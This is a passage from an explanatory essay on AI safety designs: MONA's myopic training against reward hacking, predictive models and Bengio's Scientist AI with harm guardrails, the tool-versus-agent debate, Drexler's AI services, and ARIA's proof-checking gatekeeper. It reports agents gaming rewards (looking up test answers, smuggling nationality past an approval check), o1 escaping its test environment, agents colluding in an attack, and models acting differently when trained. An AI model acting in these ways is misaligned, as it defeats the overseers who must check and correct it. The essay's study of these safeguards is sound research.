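MONA does not prevent gaming that takes a single step. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent single-step gaming more easily than multi-step gaming, and that developers should combine MONA with methods that help people judge individual actions. They recommend making each step as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. They admit that the steps might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how short.

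*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that this gap matters. In simple text-based worlds, reinforcement learning led language models to settle on locally rewarding strategies before they had found the safe ones, and assigning credit to steps more precisely didn't fix this. The experiments didn't test MONA, but MONA also reinforces a bad action if its reward is immediate.

The agent also has an incentive to win approval it doesn't deserve. MONA limits this to the current step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing the overseer to approve of something later. The protection this gives depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and based the approval score on whether that decision was right. The agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality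 to the copy, and the gaming returned.

They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, and not on what the step leads to. They rank several ways to produce it, from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be when the agent finishes the task. The main experiments took this approach.
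3. The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world and the overseer scores the result, which is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third option is riskier than it sounds because traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

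Even perfect approval doesn't guarantee safety. An agent could unintentionally take the first step of a scheme because that step also looks good for other reasons. It might also pursue goals it acquired in another part of its training over many steps, although MONA never rewards this. Richard Ngo warned in 2020 that an agent with myopic training might still learn to optimise for distant results in its own reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only one source of such behaviour. Unlike a quantilizer, MONA provides no upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

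### What has happened since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought gaming could do only limited harm at that point and that developers should try better monitoring first. But they thought MONA might become necessary once people could no longer count on detecting or correcting gaming. No AI company is known to have trained a leading model with MONA since. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which is similar, but they increasingly train agents on the results of long tasks.

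Most research on training such agents uses the kind of feedback that MONA rules out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that nearly all work on rewarding individual steps tries to avoid human labelling. For example, *AttnSR* (2026) estimates which earlier steps mattered most to the agent's final answer, then rewards or penalises them according to how good the answer was. On simulated science tasks, this improved performance throughout training and used 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. A developer who adopted MONA would give up gains like these. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for reward hacking, and names rewarding only the outcome as a major weakness in long tasks.

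Heath's study is the main independent attempt to build on MONA. He replaced the perfect approval scores in the camera experiment with scores from two simple classifiers, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict gaming. His best agent never gamed the reward but did what he intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to game, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. It also doesn't show whether longer training would bring back the performance, the gaming or both.

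### Dividing alignment research into steps

MONA suits alignment research in one respect. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method most valuable when people can't measure the outcome well, and nobody has a reliable score for whether a theory of alignment is right. Ordinary training would have to use a substitute, such as how convincing the final report is, and the agent could spend the whole project making the report convincing. Because such a score is misleading, little is lost when MONA doesn't train on it.

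Some parts of the work also divide naturally into steps. A researcher can judge whether an experiment has a proper control group, whether a program does what the plan says, or whether a conclusion follows from the data. Choosing what to study is harder to judge, because the value of a research direction may not become clear for months or years. For those choices, an agent trained with MONA would learn to propose what its overseers already find promising. That may be enough for careful work on an established programme, but perhaps not if progress depends on an idea that looks wrong at first. The method also assumes that people can judge alignment research at all, which is disputed.

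Overseers could learn from finished projects and better judge which actions to approve in the next round of training. Real results would then influence the agent slowly, through the overseers' understanding of what worked. But if they had been misled about a project's results, they would learn to approve the wrong actions.

Even where people judge steps well, rating them could take too much time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps take expertise and careful labelling. At ten minutes per step, an expert would need about 167 hours to rate a project with 1,000 steps. Rating 1,000 such projects for training would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. Developers would almost certainly train an AI to predict the experts' ratings, and the safety of the design would then depend on how accurate those predictions remained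 as the agent learned to score highly on them.

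## Predictors instead of agents

MONA makes an agent less far-sighted. Other researchers propose building predictors instead of agents. A predictor estimates what is true or what will happen, but doesn't choose its answers in order to change anything. People could use the predictions in research, or to check the actions that another AI proposes.

Many people call such systems tools. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion, one commenter suggests that a tool separates finding an answer from presenting it. Suppose a patient asks how to get rid of a disease. An agent whose only goal was to end the disease might give any reply that would do so, even one so frightening that it drove the patient to suicide. A tool would estimate the effects of each treatment and then report them plainly.

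### Asking for a paper from the future

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares the process that collects this text to a camera pointed at the world. To predict the text well, a model needs some knowledge of the world that produced it, such as who wrote it and why.

A prompt makes the model predict as if a certain text had already been recorded. The model infers what kind of world would have produced that text and continues the text to fit. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project, followed by the heading of a report from a year later, the model has to predict what the researcher probably discovered in between. People could use such prompts to obtain research that nobody has done yet.

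Hubinger and colleagues' main example is alignment research. They gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. This is a realistic continuation, since a paper with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", naming a well-known alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt, because a document that merely claims to solve alignment would also fit the prompt.

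A prompt can specify what a camera records but not what is true. If a camera is pointed at a diamond, a recording that shows the diamond in place could mean that it is safe, or that a thief has taken it and put a screen showing its image in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt that includes leading researchers' praise for a paper specifies a paper they would praise, whether or not it is right.

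Asking a predictive model for a paper from 2050 might give access to much more advanced research. But GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text dated in the future as present-day text with a false date. It often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model on text in chronological order, or labelling all its training text with the true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a future date.

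### When the predicted author is a misaligned AI

A predictor may infer that a misaligned AI wrote the requested paper. It would then predict what that AI would write, including any attempt to manipulate readers. The resulting paper could be dangerous even if the predictor has no goals of its own.

The table shows how the problem depends on the request. The second and third columns give invented probabilities that each kind of paper would appear with people or a misaligned AI as its author. The last column gives the chance that the AI is the author if such a paper appears.

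| Requested paper | Written by people | Written by a misaligned AI | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest advance, this year | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| A major advance, this year | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| An apparent full solution, this year | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99% |
| An apparent full solution, in 2050 | 5% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is equally likely to write the paper in each of the first three rows. It becomes the probable author of the full solution because people are so unlikely to produce one this year. People have a better chance by 2050, but there may be many more AIs by then.

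Hubinger and colleagues would therefore ask the model to predict people doing difficult work in a world without AIs. For example, the prompt could include news reports that governments had halted AI development. If the reports made an AI author a hundred times less likely, its share in the last row would fall from 80% to about 4%. But an AI could also have faked the reports. Another remedy is to remove from the training data whatever makes the request implausible, though the model might then learn to predict the effects of the removal. The model might also infer a world in which alignment research is further ahead, which would make a strange explanation less likely.

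These remedies limit how impressive a paper people can safely request, but not how much work they can get. Hubinger and colleagues call the approach the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from language models. They mean slightly superhuman at each separate task, and they would allow a model to predict many such researchers working for a long time.

They also assume that training produces a real predictor and not a deceptive agent imitating one. They think this is relatively likely because prediction is a simple objective, and they hope researchers can check by examining the model's internals.

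Since 2023, it has become less natural to assume that a human wrote a given text. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts alone would give a predictor grounds to attribute an impressive new proof to an AI. Companies also routinely ask models to predict an AI, which Hubinger and colleagues call highly unsafe. A chatbot's prompt presents a conversation with an AI assistant, and the model supplies the assistant's replies.

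### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor that explains what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this design Scientist AI. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They foresee using it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more intelligent AI safely.

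*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program first sorts the training data into facts and claims. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a certain source said something on a certain date. If a newspaper predicts that the world will warm by 1.5°C by 2035, the dataset records as fact only that the newspaper said so. The AI has to work out from all the evidence whether the world will warm that much.

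The part that answers such questions, the Predictor, is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from certain initial probabilities and updating them on all the data. Each question then has one correct probability, so more computing power should make the Predictor more accurate without giving it an incentive to please people. A second part, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that would help the Predictor. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer could outline a proof, which people could also read, and the Predictor could estimate the probability that each step is correct.

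Developers must also never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its predictions, or it might learn to cause what it predicts, like the oracle that could start a bank run. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts defeat and then throws the match. Training therefore uses a fixed dataset, and developers must not choose between versions of the Predictor based on how each version's forecasts turned out after release. They may add those outcomes to the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked.

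### Checking whether an action is harmful

The system uses such forecasts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it estimates the probability of a harmful event H in two cases:

change in log-odds = logit Q(H if released) − logit Q(H if withheld)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, and logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if the change reaches a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were otherwise 1% (an invented figure), releasing the 55% estimate would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 and raise the log-odds by 3.7, so the system would withhold the answer.

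A guardrail can use the same comparison to judge whether an AI agent's next action is too dangerous. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If checking each action took as much computing power as the agent used to choose it, the alignment tax would be 100%. That is high, but there is no capability ceiling unless the guardrail vetoes actions the task needs.

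Small risks can add up over many answers, as they do over a quantilizer's many choices. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01, which is about a 1% increase in the odds. A thousand answers could then raise the odds by a factor of about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it to the designers of each system to show that the total risk stays acceptable.

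### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm and so lets a catastrophe through. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

They define R by imagining randomly generated, untrained Predictors sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the correct ones. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

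The inequality follows from these definitions in a few lines. The harder question is whether C and R are small, since nobody can calculate either. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. They say this calculation is only illustrative. A single mistaken belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all of the errors and make dangerous Predictors far more common.

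They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm. A hidden agent could still form inside the Predictor, but it would have to make the same coordinated errors, and training penalises errors. Researchers could test this by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. If they found many dangerous ones, the claim would be false, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse, groups of interacting Predictors or agents that people build on top of a Predictor. It also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't protect against dangers that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the chance of training a dangerous system extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", but nobody has shown that a real training run meets those conditions.

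### What LawZero has tested

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. TRT World reports that he planned to demonstrate the method on openly available models, then ask donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

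LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances during training, a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained and behave differently. This matters for safety tests in general, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI, and LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI by November 2026. Bengio has not relied on the design alone. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he called for companies to stop developing ever more capable AI.

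### Is agency the dangerous ingredient?

The case for predictors depends on the idea that agency is much of what makes capable AI dangerous. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use "Property X" to mean a cluster of traits that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness, which is an understanding of power and how to influence events. They argue that a system becomes intrinsically dangerous when it has both high capability and a lot of Property X. They compare capability to the electricity a country generates and Property X to the carbon emitted in generating it, since a country can safely use a lot of electricity if it is generated cleanly.

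To illustrate the idea, the researchers rated how much Property X several systems have. The protein-folding program AlphaFold got "none/low", and ChatGPT got "low/medium". Gato, a Google DeepMind system that could play games and control a robot arm, got "high", although few people would call it more capable than ChatGPT. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They expect other experts to agree, but acknowledge that Property X has no accepted definition or measure.

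A system with low agency can still contribute to harm. People can misuse correct predictions, just as they can misuse verified answers, and Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands (Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026)). Predictors might also make other people's agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that tools that are good at planning will speed up whatever agents arrive later. In the earlier formula for total risk, a predictor with a low risk of its own could still raise the background risk.

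Matteucci and colleagues think that AI with little Property X could provide most of the benefits people hope for, including new drugs, new materials and fusion power. They expect it to speed up any task on which people have already made progress together. But they say that limits on Property X would matter most in areas such as long-term strategy and autonomous scientific discovery. A predictor could therefore help alignment researchers a great deal, yet fall well short of an AI that does the research alone.

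### Why agents may outperform tools

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people who restrict AI to being a tool will lose more than its ability to act. The argument has three premises:

1. *Agents get more done.* A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out every action.
2. *Agents also learn and think better.* An agent can learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run. A tool has to make do with what people give it.
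3. *People will choose whatever works better.* Agents will be worth more money, so companies will build and sell them.

If all three premises are true, a world that relied on tools for safety would not last. The second matters most, because it implies that agents would be better than tools even at answering questions.

Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a compound breaks down, within a range of 1,024 degrees. The chemist can find it in ten tests by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Picking temperatures at random would take about 1,500 tests on average.

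Two further arguments suggest that tools could turn into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this. For example, OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that must find the best plan for using its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent.

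### Can a predictor choose experiments?

The chemist's method improves on random testing by a factor of 150, but it is a fixed rule that a very simple program could follow. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs in a similar way, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. One standard method is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information:

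expected information = U(now) − Σ P(o) U(after o)

U is the uncertainty about which theory is right, in bits, and the sum covers every possible outcome o. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, so it would reduce the uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average. Another would give a positive result 60% of the time under the first and 50% under the second, and would reduce it by only 0.007 bits. A predictor can supply these probabilities, and a short program can then pick the first experiment. The guardrail can block that experiment if it looks dangerous.

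Choosing what to study is harder, because a result can be informative without being important. In the formula, a bit of information about alignment counts the same as a bit about the weather. People could decide which questions matter and leave the program to choose experiments, but they would have to decide again whenever the results suggested a new direction.

Some research steps are also useful only later. Building a measuring instrument provides little information by itself, so a rule that considers only the next experiment might never select it. To account for later benefits, a program would have to search for long plans. *AI Safety* (2026) describes roughly this design for Scientist AI, in which the Predictor stays non-agentic while separate software receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. People can inspect that software more easily than a neural network, but the whole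 system would have long-range planning and, through the Predictor, strategic awareness, which are the main ingredients of Property X.

Existing systems show that the jobs can at least be divided. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built a test system called Albert in which one part explores, a second proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third decides which hypothesis to test next, but the exploring part operates laboratory tools directly. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI helped develop, is agentic. People give it a broad direction, and it comes up with ideas and runs the experiments itself. Neither system shows whether a non-agentic version would have done worse.

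### Tools and agents in 2025 and 2026

Gwern's argument has held up well so far. Developers made rapid progress by rewarding models for sequences of actions that solved problems with checkable answers. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. The strongest systems of 2025 and 2026 were also trained as agents. Even in mathematics, which should suit a tool because proving a theorem requires no action in the outside world, OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

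The third premise has held up equally well. Infobae reports that in January 2026 Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still focusing on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

Defenders of tools can reply that the leading agents get much of their ability from prediction, since reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text. They can also say that choosing training data or dividing up a calculation is a very limited kind of agency, which a system could have without any long-term goals in the world. And nobody has spent as much on a system like Scientist AI as companies have spent on agents, so the comparison is uneven. TIME quotes Bengio as calling the choice between agents and no benefits a false one. That may be right, but for now a developer who rejects agents has to give up working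 systems for an unproven one.

Gwern's argument is weakest against predictors used as guardrails, because a company can add a guardrail without giving up its agents. But the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks. If agents do learn faster than predictors, building a good enough guardrail will get harder as agents improve.

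## AI confined to specified and checked tasks

A company that wants to keep using agents can limit what it asks each one to do. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services would divide research and engineering among many systems, each with a bounded task and a fixed allowance of time and resources. Guaranteed safe AI would let a system act only after a checker accepts a proof that the probability of harm stays below a set limit.

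An AI confined to specified and checked tasks has bounded autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could do little except drive. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control, so designers can make a system safer by limiting any one of the three. According to the Consensus, tasks very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence.

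### Research by many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses translation to show how an AI could be both very capable and confined. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It might translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps more than any person does. But optimising the system for quality and efficiency penalises any computation used for something else. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead a system to form strategies of its own.

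He expects services to eventually cover almost every task. When people want something no existing service provides, other services help build it by interpreting the request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, testing the result and monitoring it in use. Together, the services are then as versatile as a general agent, though no single one has to be.

Services could improve AI itself in the same way. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can gradually take over AI research. By 2017 researchers had automated searches for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what to search through. Suppose one service proposes changes to a training method, another tests them and a third compares the results. Developers then use the best change to build next year's services, including these three. AI has then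 improved AI without any system rewriting itself, and each service stopped when its job was done. Drexler thinks an agent that redesigned itself would be strictly harder to build and would offer nothing extra.

He also wants to keep development separate from use. A translation service does not need to be able to build AI, so its developers can leave that ability out. They can also test the finished service thoroughly before releasing it, because it will not keep changing itself.

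### Would an integrated agent be faster?

A single agent might still be faster than the services, because it never has to wait for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that services do 90% of a research project a hundred times as fast as people would, and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project then goes about nine times as fast as it would with people alone. An agent that did everything at the higher speed would go a hundred times as fast, so the services would take about eleven times as long as the agent.

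Drexler replies that people do not have to take part in the fast part of the process. He distinguishes basic research, which produces better algorithms and training methods, from applications, which act in the world. He thinks basic research could safely run quickly with little human guidance. Applications need a lot of guidance, but developers would want that anyway because it is how they learn what their customers need.

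This keeps the speed by taking people out of much of the work, so a misaligned service could slip a flaw into a training method that every later service depends on. Drexler expects developers to keep the separate research tasks open to inspection and to use AI to criticise and monitor other AI. Shah and colleagues also would not rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. In both plans, safety at high speed depends on how good the AI monitors are.

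### Could the services become an agent?

Services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent. For example, a company with separate services that study the market, write software and spend money could add another service to coordinate them. The company could tell the coordinator to increase profits, let it assign work to the other services and renew its budget every month. The other services would still have bounded tasks, but the combined system would pursue a goal indefinitely.

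Drexler argues that a group of AI systems need not act like a single agent, even if every member is highly rational, and that collusion between systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Developers can decide how much computing power each component gets, which others it can communicate with and whether it can change, even if nobody understands how it works inside. In the example, the company could give the coordinator one project at a time and erase its memory afterwards. But Drexler acknowledges that how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging needs further study, and that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

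The OpenAI agents' joint attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that people can always disrupt collusion easily. It does not directly test Drexler's design, because the agents were all taking the same cybersecurity test rather than performing different bounded tasks.

Drexler also expected high-level services to arrive before general agents. But the leading systems are general-purpose agents, so a company that wanted his design today would mostly be giving narrow tasks to broad systems. That would limit what the systems are used for without removing the abilities that Yudkowsky worries about in his comparison with red and blue cars.

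Some evidence suggests that such limits can leave an AI's performance on everyday work largely intact. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a small test on business software, in which the limited AI could propose only permitted actions, and each had to pass checks before it was carried out. It completed 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 17 for an AI without the limits. The unrestricted AI twice changed the wrong record, and the limited one did nothing unsafe. However, with only 25 tasks, this result is consistent with a true rate of unsafe actions as high as 11%. The limits also worked partly by catching honest mistakes, and an AI trying to do harm might find a harmful action among the permitted ones.

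### A gatekeeper that demands proof

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes checking the consequences of an AI's actions as well as its permissions. The document launched a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British research funding agency. It applies guaranteed safe AI, an approach that Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others described in another paper that year.

Dalrymple's complaint about ordinary safety testing is that it covers only the cases somebody has tried. Testers put a finite set of questions to a model, or skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. Either method can reveal a problem, but neither gives much assurance that there are no others. He wants a guarantee that holds for every plausible starting condition, which requires three things:

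- *A world model.* This is a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI will affect.
- *A safety specification.* This defines the unacceptable outcomes and sets a limit on their probability.
- *A proof certificate.* This is evidence that the AI meets the specification, in a form that a simple program can check.

AI models help to write all three. People audit the world model and the specification, and the checker deals with the certificate. As with proofs in pure mathematics, nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. (He later widened the programme to include some methods that estimate the probability of harm without strictly proving a limit.)

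His example of a specification counts only the harm that the AI makes happen:

P(harm if the AI acts, but no harm if it does nothing) ≤ p

Without the second condition, an AI could fail the check because of accidents it had nothing to do with.

### Balancing an electricity grid

One application on Dalrymple's list is real-time power dispatch, which means deciding from moment to moment which power stations and batteries should supply a grid. Supply has to match demand continuously, and wind, solar power and storage make this harder to arrange. With invented details, the work might go like this:

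1. Engineers and AI assistants build a world model of the grid. It covers the power lines, the generators and batteries, and the possible patterns of weather, demand and equipment failure.
2. The grid's operator and the people who depend on it agree on a specification. The AI may cause a blackout with a probability of at most 0.02% a year.
3. Developers train a neural network to run the simulated grid cheaply. When a verifier finds a situation in which the network breaks the specification, they add it to the training.
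4. An AI searches for a certificate, and the checker accepts or rejects it.
5. Once the network is running the real grid, a monitor compares incoming readings with the world model. If they don't match, or if the verifier can't confirm that the next action is safe, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

One kind of certificate is a function V that gives each possible state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any blackout. The proof has to show that, with the network in control, the expected score rises by at most c from one step to the next. It then follows that

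P(blackout within T steps) ≤ V(start) + cT

Suppose V(start) is 0.00001, c is one billionth and the network acts every five minutes. A year has 105,120 steps, so the chance of a blackout that year is at most about 0.012%, which is within the limit. This bound covers all blackouts in the model, including those the AI causes. It applies to the combined effect of a year's decisions, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee weakens with each new choice.

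The grid loses some of the AI's benefit whenever the backup runs. Suppose a storm has damaged a line, and the network proposes emptying the batteries to meet the evening peak. If the verifier can't confirm that the grid would also survive losing a power station, the backup controller holds the batteries in reserve and burns more gas. If the network saves £10,000 an hour compared with existing methods and the backup saves nothing, running the backup a fifth of the time reduces the average savings to £8,000 an hour.

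### Earning enough to wait

A safer grid does not stop another developer from releasing a dangerous AI. Dalrymple hoped that the leading AI players would agree, for a limited period, to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. They would spend that time building defences against rogue AI, after which it would be safe to use AI freely. He thought players could accept this if the period was shorter than 15 years and if safeguarded AI earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime.

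An appendix treats the decision as a game between two players. If they earn a share s of AI's value for T years and all of it afterwards, the total share they keep is

d + s(1 − d)

Here d is the weight given to everything that happens after the wait. At the 5.33% interest rate in the appendix, d is 1/1.0533^T. The table applies this formula to Dalrymple's figures.

| Case | Years of waiting | Share earned meanwhile | Total share kept |
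|---|---|---|---|
| How he thought people saw the approach in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| His targets | 15 | 5% | 49% |
| How he hoped people would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What he hoped would turn out to be true | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance that unrestricted AI causes an accident, which he treats as the least confident assumption, and he counts an accident as worth nothing. A player who broke the agreement and won the race would then get about half of AI's full value on average. If gatekeepers prevent nearly all accidents, keeping the agreement is better when it preserves more than about half of the full value, and his targets almost exactly meet that threshold. Cutting the wait from 15 years to 10 would raise the total share preserved by 13 percentage points, while raising early earnings from 5% to 16.9% would raise it by only 6.

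The argument depends on how dangerous the players think unrestricted AI is. A player who put the chance of an accident at 10% would expect about 90% of the full value from breaking the agreement and winning. Even the most hopeful case in the table would not keep that player in the agreement.

### The move to cybersecurity

By late 2026 ARIA had abandoned much of this plan. It had intended to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the gatekeeper's AI components. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the award because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the abilities he needed anyway.

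ARIA (2024) planned £5.4 million for ten teams to prepare applications, followed by a second phase worth £8.4 million, but it later dropped the second phase for physical systems such as the grid. ARIA's web page on the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anybody can use an equally powerful model without a gatekeeper, a gatekeeper can still protect a particular grid but not the world.

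Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple as director. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into. In the earlier formula for total risk, Dalrymple's plan would have lowered both the risk from the safeguarded systems and the background risk from everyone else's AI, while Ammann's works mainly on the background risk.

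Verified software has a good record against attackers. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as the operating-system core seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the time and money needed to write the proofs. Inc. Russia reports that researchers recently used an AI tool to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar job had once taken three specialists five months. In October 2026, the start-up Harmonic said that its AI for mathematical proofs could also verify programs in C and chip designs, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Dalrymple seems to have been right to expect that others would develop such abilities without ARIA's money.

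The change also made the work more public. In 2024 Dalrymple warned that AI able to satisfy any specification could satisfy harmful ones too, so he wanted ARIA to keep the AI components secret. The tools that remain are open source by default, and he hopes AI companies will train their models on them. This training should improve cyber defence, but it could also make the models more capable generally.

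ARIA has so far delivered mostly groundwork. It lists 22 projects on the theory of world models, specifications and certificates, seven of which had closed by August 2026. One applications team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the process. In November 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for verified security software, which teams would build in eight-week cycles while a partner tried to break it. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the previous call. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA does not appear to have announced a working gatekeeper for a grid or any other physical system.

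### When the world model is wrong

A proof about the grid is strictly a proof about the world model of the grid. Let p be the limit that the proof establishes, and let m be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. For the real grid, the most that anyone can conclude is

P(harm) ≤ p + m

If p is one in a million and m is 1%, the bound is just over 1%, and proving a p a thousand times smaller would barely lower it.

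Training can make this worse. A network that learns to save money in the simulated grid will favour any action that the world model wrongly predicts to be cheap and safe. This is specification gaming against the world model, and such actions would pass the checker.

Software engineers already know that formally verified code can still fail. Will Wilson, who runs the software company Antithesis, told reporters that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes, according to Inc. Russia. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

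Dalrymple wants models that leave uncertain quantities open and proofs that hold whatever those quantities are, since he does not assume that people can write a single correct model. If nobody knows how often a new battery fails, the proof could cover every rate from 0.1% to 5%. The width of such a range is another of Byrnes's dials. Widening it makes the model less likely to be wrong but makes it harder to prove that a useful action is safe, so the backup runs more often.

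Monitoring adds protection if a failure comes with some warning. It does not help with harm that the sensors never record or that is over before the backup can respond.

Dalrymple also proposes trying the method first only on systems that scientists already broadly understand, can measure, and can predict without small initial differences greatly changing the result. A grid meets these conditions, but a treaty negotiation does not, because nobody has equations for how the other side will respond. For tasks like negotiation, requiring a proof limits what an AI can do, however much computing power it has, because the necessary science is missing.

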